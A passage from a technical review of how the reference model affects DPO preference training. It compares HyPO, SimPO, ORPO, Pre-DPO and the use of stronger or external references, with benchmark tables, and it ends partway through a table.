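Pairs with a positive reference margin keep their ordinary DPO weight. When the reference margin is negative (a pessimistic pair), the weight now depends only on the policy margin and stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the example with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, this change raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

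HyPO replaces negative reference margins with zero, which no change of reference model could reproduce. Suppose the log-probabilities of responses A, B and C under the reference are −12, −10 and −11, and the labels put A above B, B above C and A above C. The reference margins are −2, 1 and −1, which HyPO turns into 0, 1 and 0. Under any real model, the margins for A over B and B over C must add up to the margin for A over C, and these no longer do. So part of the theory behind DPO, in which the optimal policy is a reweighted version of one particular reference, no longer holds for HyPO.

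The cleanest test is a matched run, in which DPO and HyPO started from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B and trained on UltraFeedback with the same settings, including a β of 0.01. Both used the SFT model as the reference. (HyPO's headline results also use a stronger reference and an extra fixed margin, so they don't isolate the clipping.)

| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs that the policy ranks correctly | 55.9% | 60.4% |
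| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 21.9 | 28.5 |
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.1% | 55.9% |

The rise in ranking accuracy in the first row is weak evidence of better quality. It was expected, because HyPO trains directly for a correct ranking on pairs where DPO does not, and earlier experiments found that ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions. The head-to-head result is better evidence, although it comes from only one run of each method. Its sampling error over 805 instructions is below two points, and the length-controlled gain of 4.5 points is also larger than the usual chance differences between finished models.

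The low β makes the result harder to interpret. For a pair whose margin is −100 under the reference and has risen to −57 under the policy, DPO gives a weight of 0.39 and HyPO gives 0.64. That difference is real but much smaller than the near-total loss of signal in the worked example. HyPO also raises the average weight, so part of the gain might come from stronger training overall. Because many pessimistic pairs have a long chosen response, HyPO may also push the policy towards longer answers, which would fit the larger gain in the raw win rate.

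Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the label is sometimes wrong and the reference is right to favour the rejected response. DPO lowers the weight of such a pair once the policy's margin is above the reference's, whereas HyPO keeps training the policy to widen the margin, and so may amplify the error. This could matter for the UltraFeedback pairs whose responses are nearly equal.

### Penalising the reference's own answer

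*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes a related method that puts extra pressure on pairs the policy still gets wrong, but does so by penalising a response outside the dataset. The reference model first answers every prompt by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on the probability the policy gives to that answer.

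The penalty applies only while the policy margin is negative. In the best version, it is proportional to the size of the error, so a pair with a margin of −20 gets twice the penalty of one at −10. Sun reasons that the reference's own answer shows what the policy is likely to keep imitating unless corrected. In the standard setup, this partly reverses the reference's usual role, because training pushes the policy away from the reference's own answer on prompts where the penalty is active.

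On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 41.84 with plain DPO to 46.35, and Gemma-2-9B's from 66.90 to 78.22. SimPO scored 44.01 on Llama and 73.08 on Gemma. The form of the penalty made a large difference on Llama. Measuring the penalised probability relative to the reference model's lowered the score to 43.94, and penalising each token separately lowered it to 41.36, slightly below plain DPO.

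Sun ranked the settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, the same scores the paper reports, so the best figures are probably too high. The fifth-best setting on Llama scored 43.52, below SimPO. The gain on Gemma is more convincing, since its five best settings all scored above 76. Sun also notes that the reference's answer may be acceptable, in which case the penalty teaches the policy to avoid a good response. Sun adds that nobody has yet tested the method on reasoning, factual accuracy or safety.

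### More weight or less?

Pan et al. and Yuan et al. both predict that a stronger reference will help by raising the weight of the pairs that should count more. They disagree about the pairs that even the stronger reference gets wrong. Pan et al. would let the weight of pairs that conflict with the reference fall, while Yuan et al.'s conference slides recommend ignoring the reference on these pessimistic pairs to "optimize hardest examples".

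The two groups of pairs only partly overlap. Suppose a pair has a margin of −50 under the initial policy and −10 under the guiding reference. The pair is pessimistic, but the first run raised its margin by 40. With β at 0.1, its starting weight is 0.98 under Pan and colleagues' method and 0.99 under HyPO. By the time the policy's margin reaches −10, the weights have fallen to 0.50 and 0.73. If the guiding reference's margin is −60 instead, the starting weights are 0.27 under Pan and colleagues' method and 0.99 under HyPO. The methods differ most on pairs like this one, which the reference ranks wrongly and on which the first run made no progress.

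Existing results don't settle which pairs should get more weight. FocalPO, a DPO variant by Tong Liu and colleagues (2025), gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, roughly the opposite of HyPO. In Yuan and colleagues' own comparison on Llama-3-8B, FocalPO scored 27.2, against 24.3 for DPO and 28.8 for HyPO in its basic form. Both methods beat DPO, and the 1.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

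A direct test would fix one guiding reference and identify the disputed pairs. One run would train on them with their ordinary DPO weights, another would set their reference margins to zero, as HyPO does, and a third would leave them out. Everything else would stay the same, including β and the total weight in each batch, so that no run trained more strongly overall. A fourth run should raise the weights of an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, to check whether the choice of pairs matters.

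The experimenters would also need several independent judges, preferably people, to relabel the disputed pairs, and would have to compare pairs of similar length. If leaving the pairs out gave the best policy even where the judges confirmed the original label, the result would support Pan and colleagues. It would support Yuan and colleagues if HyPO did best on the confirmed pairs. If HyPO did best on the confirmed pairs but omission did best on the others, the right weight would depend on label quality, which can't be determined from the reference margin alone.

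## Experiments that remove the reference

If the reference model acts as a regulariser, training without it should produce a noticeably worse model unless something else replaces it. Some experiments only delete the reference from the DPO loss. Others also add new ways to control training, as the popular method SimPO does, and these often do better than DPO.

### Having no reference amounts to having a uniform one

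Deleting the reference margin from the loss on a pair leaves

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta),$$

where $m_\theta$ is the policy margin. The implicit reward is now just β times the policy's own log-probability. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to an objective in which a bonus for entropy replaces the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)\big].$$

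Entropy, $H$, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over responses. The objective is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The proof follows the DPO derivation, except that the optimal policy is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which doesn't depend on the reference model.

An entropy bonus is also a KL penalty in disguise. Suppose there are $N$ possible responses and a uniform reference $u$ gives each of them a probability of $1/N$. Then

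$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta\log N.$$

The last term is a constant, so both objectives have the same optimum. Deleting the reference is therefore equivalent to using the weakest possible reference, a model that generates random tokens and has a margin of zero on every pair.

In theory, removing the reference should leave the optimal policy producing mostly bad answers unless β is tiny. If good answers had a reward of 1, all others had 0, and one random string in $10^{1000}$ were good, β would have to fall below about 0.0004 before good answers made up half the optimal policy's output. Real training never gets near that optimum, because the policy starts as a competent SFT model and training stops early.

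### The controlled comparison

Liu and colleagues trained the same SFT version of Mistral 7B with three losses, choosing the best β for each. The first was ordinary DPO with the SFT model as the reference, and the second had no reference. The third used the probability of the prompt given the response, $p(x\mid y)$, as the reward. By Bayes' theorem this equals $\pi(y\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$, and $p(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. This leaves DPO with an unconditional language model, $p(y)$, as the reference. They computed $p(y)$ with the SFT model, without showing it the prompt.

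| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average answer length (tokens) | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before training | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% | – |
| SFT model as reference (DPO) | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% | 100 |
| SFT model without the prompt as reference | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% | 0.01 |

Removing the reference lowered the score by 3.4 points, about two-fifths of DPO's gain. That difference is larger than chance usually produces between two finished models, although each score comes from a single run. The policy without a reference still ranked the most held-out pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy was again a poor guide to answer quality.

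The best β of 100 is surprisingly large compared with DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger entropy bonus helps to prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation is the pair weight, which is $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ without a reference. At a β of 100, this weight is 0.99995 when the policy margin is −0.1 and 0.00005 when it is +0.1. The policy therefore learns from a pair until it ranks the two responses correctly, and learns almost nothing from it afterwards. This may limit how far the policy drifts.

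Without the prompt, the reference model's probabilities reflect how fluent an answer is but not what the user asked. Training with this reference scored only 0.8 points higher than training without one, too small a gap to count as a difference, but it kept answers almost as short as DPO's. Including the prompt added another 2.6 points, slightly more than chance would usually explain. A model of fluent text seems to be enough to control length, while the gain in quality seems to require a reference that responds to the prompt.

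### Why the answers got longer

Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. DPO cancels most of this effect by subtracting the reference's log-probability, which falls with length in much the same way. The effect remains in full when the reference is uniform.

If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and both average a log-probability of −1 per token, the policy margin is −100. Swapping the lengths makes the margin +100. Under self-reference, both pairs start with a weight of 0.5. Without a reference, and with β at 0.1, the weights start at 0.99995 and 0.00005 respectively, so the policy learns almost entirely from pairs in which the chosen response is longer. A β of 100 makes the weights even more unequal.

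In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured length bias on held-out responses by correlating each response's length with the average log-probability per token that the trained model gave it. The rank correlation was 0.82 for a model trained without a reference or any correction for length, and 0.59 for a DPO model, so the reference reduces the bias but leaves much of it.

Liu and colleagues traced the long answers to the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of an answer. Its probability strongly affects length. A model with a one-in-two chance of stopping after each paragraph writes two paragraphs on average, and one with a one-in-four chance writes four. Even ordinary DPO reduced the probability of this token more than any other common token's, and a smaller β reduced it further, which fits the growth in DPO's answers from 205 tokens to 359.

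They then compared the log-probability that each trained model gave the token at the end of chosen and rejected responses. DPO produced a larger difference between the two. Training without a reference produced a smaller difference but more extreme probabilities overall, so the model became much less likely to stop but learned less about when it should. These figures are averages over runs with different values of β, including poorly tuned ones, so they reflect each loss's general tendency and may not match its best run.

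### When the policy writes its own training data

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, which limits the damage if the policy drifts. In online RLHF, the policy keeps writing new responses for a reward model to score, so the policy can find and exploit errors in the reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the entropy bonus with the KL penalty in this setting. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and divided the entropy bonus by response length because the policy could otherwise increase it by writing longer responses.

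Every run with the entropy bonus over-optimised at a learning rate that suited the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT starting point even at a twentieth of that rate. The smallest model improved at a tenth of that rate, but it did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference, whereas the entropy bonus grows as a response becomes less probable under the policy, so nothing pulls the policy back. When they reversed the sign to reward low entropy, the smallest model stopped over-optimising, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve reliably at any setting. They ran each configuration only once, but the gap between the two penalties was large and supports the view that a reference restrains the policy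 in a way that a general preference for variety cannot.

### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO deletes the reference and makes two additions. It divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, and it subtracts a constant γ. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the resulting averages per token for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_w - s_l] - \gamma\big).$$

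Dividing by the number of tokens is called length normalisation. The constant γ is a target margin, the same for every pair. With β at 2.5 and γ at 1.2, a pair's weight stays above 0.5 until the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 0.48. At that gap, the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is about 1.6 times that of the rejected one's.

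Meng and colleagues tested the additions separately on Mistral 7B. Of the two starting models, their own SFT version scored 8.4 and the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 17.1.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | From the SFT version | From the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

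Without length normalisation, SimPO is close to the plain reference-free loss, and it did similar damage here. Its answers were long and repetitive, and it lost about half of DPO's gain over the SFT version. Length normalisation is therefore the main replacement for the reference. The target margin added a further 4.7 points in one case and 1.2 in the other.

SimPO does not explicitly penalise drift from the starting model, yet Meng and colleagues found that its policies stayed reasonably close to that model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the robustness of language models, but acknowledge that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

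Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, although they note that neither addition follows from the derivation. They see γ as a fixed substitute for DPO's reference margin. When they trained a Pythia model with DPO, the reference margins stayed within a narrow range, and they suggest that on fixed data the reference may supply little more than a bounded margin. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between individual pairs that no constant can reproduce.

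ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) constrains the policy without a reference model by adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen response to a term that compares the odds of the two responses. It scored 14.7 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, above the 13.42 of Zephyr, a DPO model with β at 0.1. DPO scored higher than ORPO, at 16.25, when Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01.

Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, and Liu and colleagues tuned DPO but used an existing score for ORPO. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods, so their comparison is better evidence. DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than ORPO from all four of their starting models, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. Developers can train without a reference model by using ORPO, but these results give them little reason to prefer doing so.

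### SimPO against a tuned DPO

SimPO is a stronger competitor to DPO. Meng and colleagues proposed it, so comparisons by other researchers are more informative, even if those researchers were promoting their own methods. Pan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, and Yuan and colleagues did so on Mistral and Llama-3. "Base" below means a pre-trained model that the researchers put through SFT themselves before preference training.

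| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.5 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
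| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 50.4 | 52.1 | 35.5 | 33.9 |

SimPO scores higher than DPO when training starts from any of the base models. When it starts from the instruction-tuned models, DPO matches or slightly beats SimPO in Pan and colleagues' results, but trails it on most scores in Yuan and colleagues'.

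Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β for DPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO, then tuned the learning rate for the best settings. Yuan and colleagues tried two values of β and two learning rates, and reused some models that Meng and colleagues had released. They picked the run with the lowest validation loss, but a low DPO loss is a weak sign of a good policy, so Yuan and colleagues may have missed better DPO runs. Pan and colleagues searched more thoroughly, but their best β for DPO on both base models was 0.005, the smallest they tried. A smaller β might have narrowed SimPO's lead in their experiments.

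Results also vary between laboratories. Meng and colleagues reported a score of 15.1 for DPO on the Mistral base model, while Yuan and colleagues reported 22.6. That difference is bigger than the one either group found between DPO and SimPO on the same model.

### Weak references or unequal lengths?

SimPO does best from base models, and Meng and colleagues suggest this is because holding a policy close to a weak reference may not help it. If they are right, DPO should catch up with SimPO as the reference improves. The table broadly fits this prediction, since the instruction-tuned references are mostly stronger.

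Another explanation, from Pan and colleagues, is that length normalisation had less to correct in the instruction-tuned models' training data. Their base models trained on UltraFeedback's original responses, whereas each instruction-tuned model trained on responses it had written itself. The two responses in a pair differed in length by an average of 46.5% of the longer one in the original data, compared with 29.6% in Llama's self-written pairs and 22.4% in Qwen's.

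Two of their models help to separate these explanations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal length-controlled win rates before preference training, 19.0 and 18.6. After training, SimPO led DPO by 9.9 points on Qwen but trailed it by 2.5 on Llama, whereas the gap should have been similar on both if the strength of the reference were decisive. The result fits the difference in data better than a difference in reference strength, although the models were imperfectly matched, because Llama was clearly stronger on Arena-Hard (18.5 against 9.4).

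Length probably doesn't fully explain SimPO's advantage over DPO. In Meng and colleagues' tests, R-DPO, which keeps the reference and adds a length penalty, scored 17.4 from the Mistral base model, against 15.1 for DPO and 21.5 for SimPO. From the Llama-3 base model it scored 17.6, against 18.2 for DPO and 22.0 for SimPO. To isolate the effect of the reference, an experiment would have to give DPO the same length normalisation and target margin as SimPO, so that the two losses differed only in whether they included the reference margins.

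Even that experiment would compare an SFT reference only with no reference. Liu and colleagues' scores rise from the uniform reference to the SFT model without the prompt, and rise again when the SFT model is given the prompt. This is consistent with stronger references being better, but both weaker references ignore the prompt, which no ordinary reference would do. The benefit could level off once the reference gives sensible probabilities to answers to the prompt, and replacing the SFT model with a stronger one would then gain little.

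## Experiments with a separately trained, stronger reference

Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger reference improves results. They trained the two initial policies from their self-reference runs, Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 (which derives from Llama 2), on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, these references score 20.55 and 34.40 respectively, far above the initial policies. The table gives the best score over the values of β they tried.

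| Initial policy | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Only one of the four external combinations clearly beat self-reference. Mistral gained 4.0 points from the Mistral reference, more than the roughly 2.3 that chance could easily produce. With the same reference, Tülu ended 2.6 points below its self-reference score and slightly below where it started. Llama 3 is much the stronger of the two references, but it gave neither policy a clear gain. Tülu scored 0.7 points higher with it than with self-reference and Mistral scored 0.9 lower, and both differences are well within chance.

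The Mistral model started at 7.57 and reached 20.25, and ordinary DPO accounts for 8.7 of the 12.7 points gained. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), describes the result as an improvement from 12.36 to 20.25, but 12.36 is the score of a self-reference run with β set too low, at 0.005.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference can help if it is compatible with the policy. They suggest that compatibility comes from similar architecture or pre-training data, since the better external reference for each policy came from the same model family as the policy.

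The comparison is imperfect because the self-reference runs used values of β from 0.005 to 0.1, whereas the external runs went up to 10 but skipped 0.02 and 0.05. Tülu's best self-reference score came at 0.02, so its external runs may have missed a better setting. The mismatch probably matters less for Mistral, because a larger β would only have kept the policy closer to a model scoring 7.57. Every score also comes from a single run on one benchmark, with no human evaluation.

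### Improvement or imitation?

Mistral's best run ended at 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55. The policy may simply have learned to imitate the reference, a process called distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher". The two models are the same size, so a developer would have done as well on this benchmark by using the reference itself.

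The best run used a β of 1, a hundred times the best value under self-reference. At that β, the DPO gradient works much like distillation. Suppose the reference margin on a pair is 30 and the policy margin is 5. The pair weight is then almost 1, so training raises the policy margin towards 30. Once the policy margin is well past 30, the weight is almost zero and training on that pair stops.

If the label on the pair is reversed, the reference margin becomes −30 and the policy margin −5, so the weight is practically zero from the start. But if the policy margin had been 40 before the reversal, it would now be −40. The weight would then be practically 1, and training would pull the policy back towards the reference. So when β is large, almost every update moves the policy's margin towards the reference's, whichever response is labelled "chosen", and the label mostly determines which differences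 between the two models get corrected.

One easy control that would separate the two explanations is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the run at a β of 1. If the policy still scored about 20, the preference data would have contributed almost nothing. A second control would be to train the same SFT model on answers written by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, without any preference pairs.

In theory, a policy trained this way should do better than its teacher. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the RLHF objective with a teacher as the reference, and proves that the optimal policy improves on the teacher. The reason is simple. Copying the teacher exactly is always an option and incurs no KL penalty, so the optimum must be worth at least as much:

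$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big).$$

Mistral's score does not improve in this way. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about the reward in the objective and a policy that reaches the optimum. The preferences in UltraFeedback may differ from those of the AlpacaEval judge, and training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

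In *daDPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a teacher as the DPO reference, with the stated aim of distillation. The teacher was Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, and the students were copies of it with 20% or 50% of the parameters removed. For about 50,000 prompts, they used the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. After fine-tuning each student on the teacher's answers, they ran DPO with either that student or the teacher as the reference.

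For the student that had lost 20% of its parameters, using the teacher as the reference raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 50.9% to 53.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference could be chance. On 300 held-out prompts, the student's wins minus its losses against the teacher rose from −31% to −9%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The student that had lost half its parameters did not benefit. Its win rate went from 12.3% to 11.3%, and its wins minus losses against the teacher went from −73.6% to −77.0%.

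Zhang and colleagues worried that replacing the reference removes the protection against large policy updates, so they also tried penalising distance from both models, with coefficients $\beta_1$ for the student and $\beta_2$ for the teacher. In terms of margins, this is DPO with a β of $\beta_1+\beta_2$ and a blended reference:

$$m_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\beta_1\,m_{\text{student}} + \beta_2\,m_{\text{teacher}}}{\beta_1+\beta_2}.$$

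The blend scored 54.0% with the first student and 12.9% with the second. Neither is clearly better than using the teacher alone.

### References with a different tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads and writes, and model families often split the same text differently. One model might treat "unhelpful" as a single token with a log-probability of −7, while another might split it into "un" and "helpful", with log-probabilities of −5 and −2. The tokens don't match, but both models give the whole word a log-probability of −7.

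DPO needs only such totals. A developer can compute the reference margins by running each response through the reference with its own tokenizer and prompt format. (A model could also produce the same text from an unusual sequence of tokens, which the total leaves out, but those sequences normally have little probability.)

Llama 3 and Tülu use different tokenizers, so Liu and colleagues take Tülu's improvement as a sign that the tokenizers don't always have to match. They find this interesting because other work has shown that DPO implicitly learns a reward for every token, which requires both models to use the same tokens. But Tülu's 0.7-point gain is too small to settle the matter, and the only clear gain in the experiment came from the one combination that shared a tokenizer.

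*Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that methods that compare models token by token need extra steps to align both the token positions and the two vocabularies. Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *CTPD* that different tokenizers make it impossible to compute the log-ratio between policy and reference, but this is true only of individual tokens, not of whole responses.

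Nguyen and colleagues need the finer comparison because their method gives some parts of a response more weight than others. They split the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary, then add up each model's log-probabilities within each piece. If every piece had a weight of 1, the log-ratios of the pieces would add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and the loss would be ordinary DPO with an external reference.

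### What makes a reference compatible

Liu and colleagues inferred compatibility from the same four scores they use it to explain. The gaps between the two external references, 4.9 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Tülu, are probably too large to be chance, so the best reference seems to depend on the policy. But even if family were irrelevant, there would be a one in four chance that both policies did best with the reference from their own family. Tülu is also only loosely matched to the Llama 3 reference, because it is built on Llama 2, an earlier generation with a different tokenizer, and has a tenth of the reference's parameters.

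In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern. They trained two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three references: the initial policy, the 70-billion-parameter SOLAR-0-70B, and a 7-billion-parameter model that Intel had already trained with DPO. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Initial policy | Before training | Itself as reference | SOLAR-0-70B as reference | Intel's 7B model as reference |
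|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | 65.84 | 68.87 | 67.86 | 70.13 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 66.10 | 68.41 | 68.90 | 69.72 |

Again, the smaller reference did better than the 70B one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the preference training Intel's model had already had. But Intel's model is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, while SOLAR-0-70B derives from Llama 2, so the difference in model family would explain the result equally well. The gains over self-reference are only about 1.3 points, and these benchmarks test which of several given answers a model assigns the highest probability, not how well it writes.

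They also warn about using public models as references. One of their own models, after training on UltraFeedback, had an average margin of 84 on that dataset, compared with −39 for the SFT model it came from. They suspect overfitting. A developer who downloads a reference often can't tell whether it was trained on the same preference pairs. If it was, its margins may reflect memorised labels. UltraFeedback was already public when Mistral and Meta released the two external references in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the problem could affect those results too.

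Other results count against model family as the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-14B, a model from another developer, as the reference. The trained model averaged 67.42 over six benchmarks, compared with 65.27 when they used the student as the reference and kept the rest of their method. Plain DPO scored 65.64, so their method's advantage over DPO depended on the external reference.

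More than two-thirds of that 2.15-point gain came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), which rose from 52.7 to 57.5, and ARC (science questions), which rose from 59.8 to 63.9. The paper reports standard errors of about 0.1 for both, which look too small. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so a score near 57% should have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gain is still encouraging, but it comes from one random seed. AlpacaEval 2 would also not show a larger gain in mathematics than in conversation.

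Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, compared a related and an unrelated reference more directly. They trained Llama 2 with the initial policy as one reference and either another fine-tuned Llama or a Mistral model as the second. They combined the two references' probabilities with a weighted harmonic mean, in which the lower probability dominates.

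The unrelated reference caused trouble at first. Le and colleagues report that models from different families can give the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, and that training sometimes diverged as a result. They fixed this by clipping: the second reference's log-probability had to stay within a set percentage of the first's. If the first gave a response −300 and the limit was 10%, the second could contribute nothing outside the range from −330 to −270. (In practice the limit varied with the response.)

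| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Related second reference | Unrelated second reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no second reference | 54% | 54% |
| Second reference, no clipping | 51% | 45% |
| Second reference, best clipping limit | 56% | 61% |

With clipping, the unrelated reference became the more useful one. Compatibility may therefore depend partly on scale, which a developer can correct, rather than being a fixed property of two model families. The evidence is limited, because the dataset was small, results varied by about five points between runs, and ranking accuracy is a poor guide to answer quality. The Mistral model was also stronger than the Llama models, so strength and family changed together. Scale also can't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. A mismatch in margins affects the pair weights most when β is 1 or 10, but their Tülu runs with the Mistral reference degenerated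 at a β of 0.1 and below and not at these higher values.

On general benchmarks, Le and colleagues' method with two additional references beat DPO by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 points for three 7-billion-parameter policies. When they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral as the second reference for the much smaller TinyLlama, the gain was only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues' more heavily pruned student did not benefit from its teacher, even though the teacher was the model it had been pruned from. Both results suggest that a weak policy may be unable to use a much stronger reference, whether or not the two come from the same model family.

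A stronger reference does not always produce a stronger policy, even when the two models share an origin. *BPO* (2024) replaced the SFT reference in online DPO with a better, preference-trained model, but this did not reliably improve the result on either of two tasks.

Compatibility could also mean closeness to the preference data, as the original DPO paper's advice on choosing a reference implies. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO solved 0.24% of a set of programming problems within five attempts when the reference was the pre-trained CodeLlama-13B, and 12.8% when it was a version fine-tuned to be closer to the preference data. This is weak evidence about the effect of the reference alone if the initial policy changed too, as it does in standard DPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) found that deliberately misaligned references lowered DPO's AlpacaEval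 2 scores, but training also started from those misaligned models.

Liu and colleagues call for better ways to measure how similar two models are, noting that the KL divergence is hard to estimate because there are so many possible responses. A simpler measure might be enough for DPO. The loss uses only the margins, so before training starts, a developer could compute the correlation between the policy's and the reference's margins on the training pairs and compare their scales. Researchers would need to test many more than four combinations to learn whether these measures predict success, including references from different families with similar benchmark scores.

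### What a 70-billion-parameter reference costs

A model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy for three passes through the data, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore takes about 3 × 6 × 7 = 126 billion operations per token in the dataset. Running a 70-billion-parameter reference over the same data once takes about 2 × 70 = 140 billion, slightly more than the training. A 7-billion-parameter reference would take 14 billion.

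For a single run, the large reference nearly doubles the total computation, from 140 to 266 billion operations per token. But its margins don't depend on β, so a developer can reuse them. Over five runs with different values of β, the large reference adds only about 20% to the total.

Memory is often the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. If the developer computes the margins in advance, the reference and the policy never have to be in memory together. At four bytes each, the margins for UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs take up about a quarter of a megabyte. Le and colleagues point out that computing margins in advance makes large references practical for people training small models on modest hardware.

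Online training loses most of this saving. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a frozen reference can take a lot of compute at scale, because it has to process every new response in full. Some strong models can't serve as references at all. Kim and colleagues give the example of proprietary models such as GPT-4, which don't provide log-probabilities for user-supplied text.

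## Experiments with a reference first trained on the preference data

A developer can make a stronger reference by training a copy of the initial policy on the preference data. This reference has the same tokenizer, size and pre-training as the policy, so it avoids most of the compatibility problems that external references can have.

Pan and colleagues published their method for doing this, Pre-DPO, at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. It takes two training runs:

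1. Train the initial policy on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO, and freeze the result. This is the guiding reference, or guide.
2. Go back to the initial policy and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide's margins in the loss.

The second run starts again from the initial policy, so the first run can affect it only through the guide's margins. Suppose a pair has a margin of −10 under the initial policy and 4 under the guide. With β at 0.1, the second run starts with a loss of 1.62 on this pair, whereas ordinary DPO would start at 0.69. The loss falls to 0.69 when the policy's margin reaches the guide's margin of 4, and goes lower only if the policy's margin rises above 4.

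### Policies that beat their reference

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used the same preference data as in their comparison of DPO with SimPO. To make the self-written pairs, each instruction-tuned model answered every UltraFeedback prompt six times, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst answers. In every preference run, they trained for one pass through the data.

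The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Each guide's score is also the score of ordinary DPO or SimPO on that model.

| Initial policy | Before training | DPO guide | Result with DPO guide | SimPO guide | Result with SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
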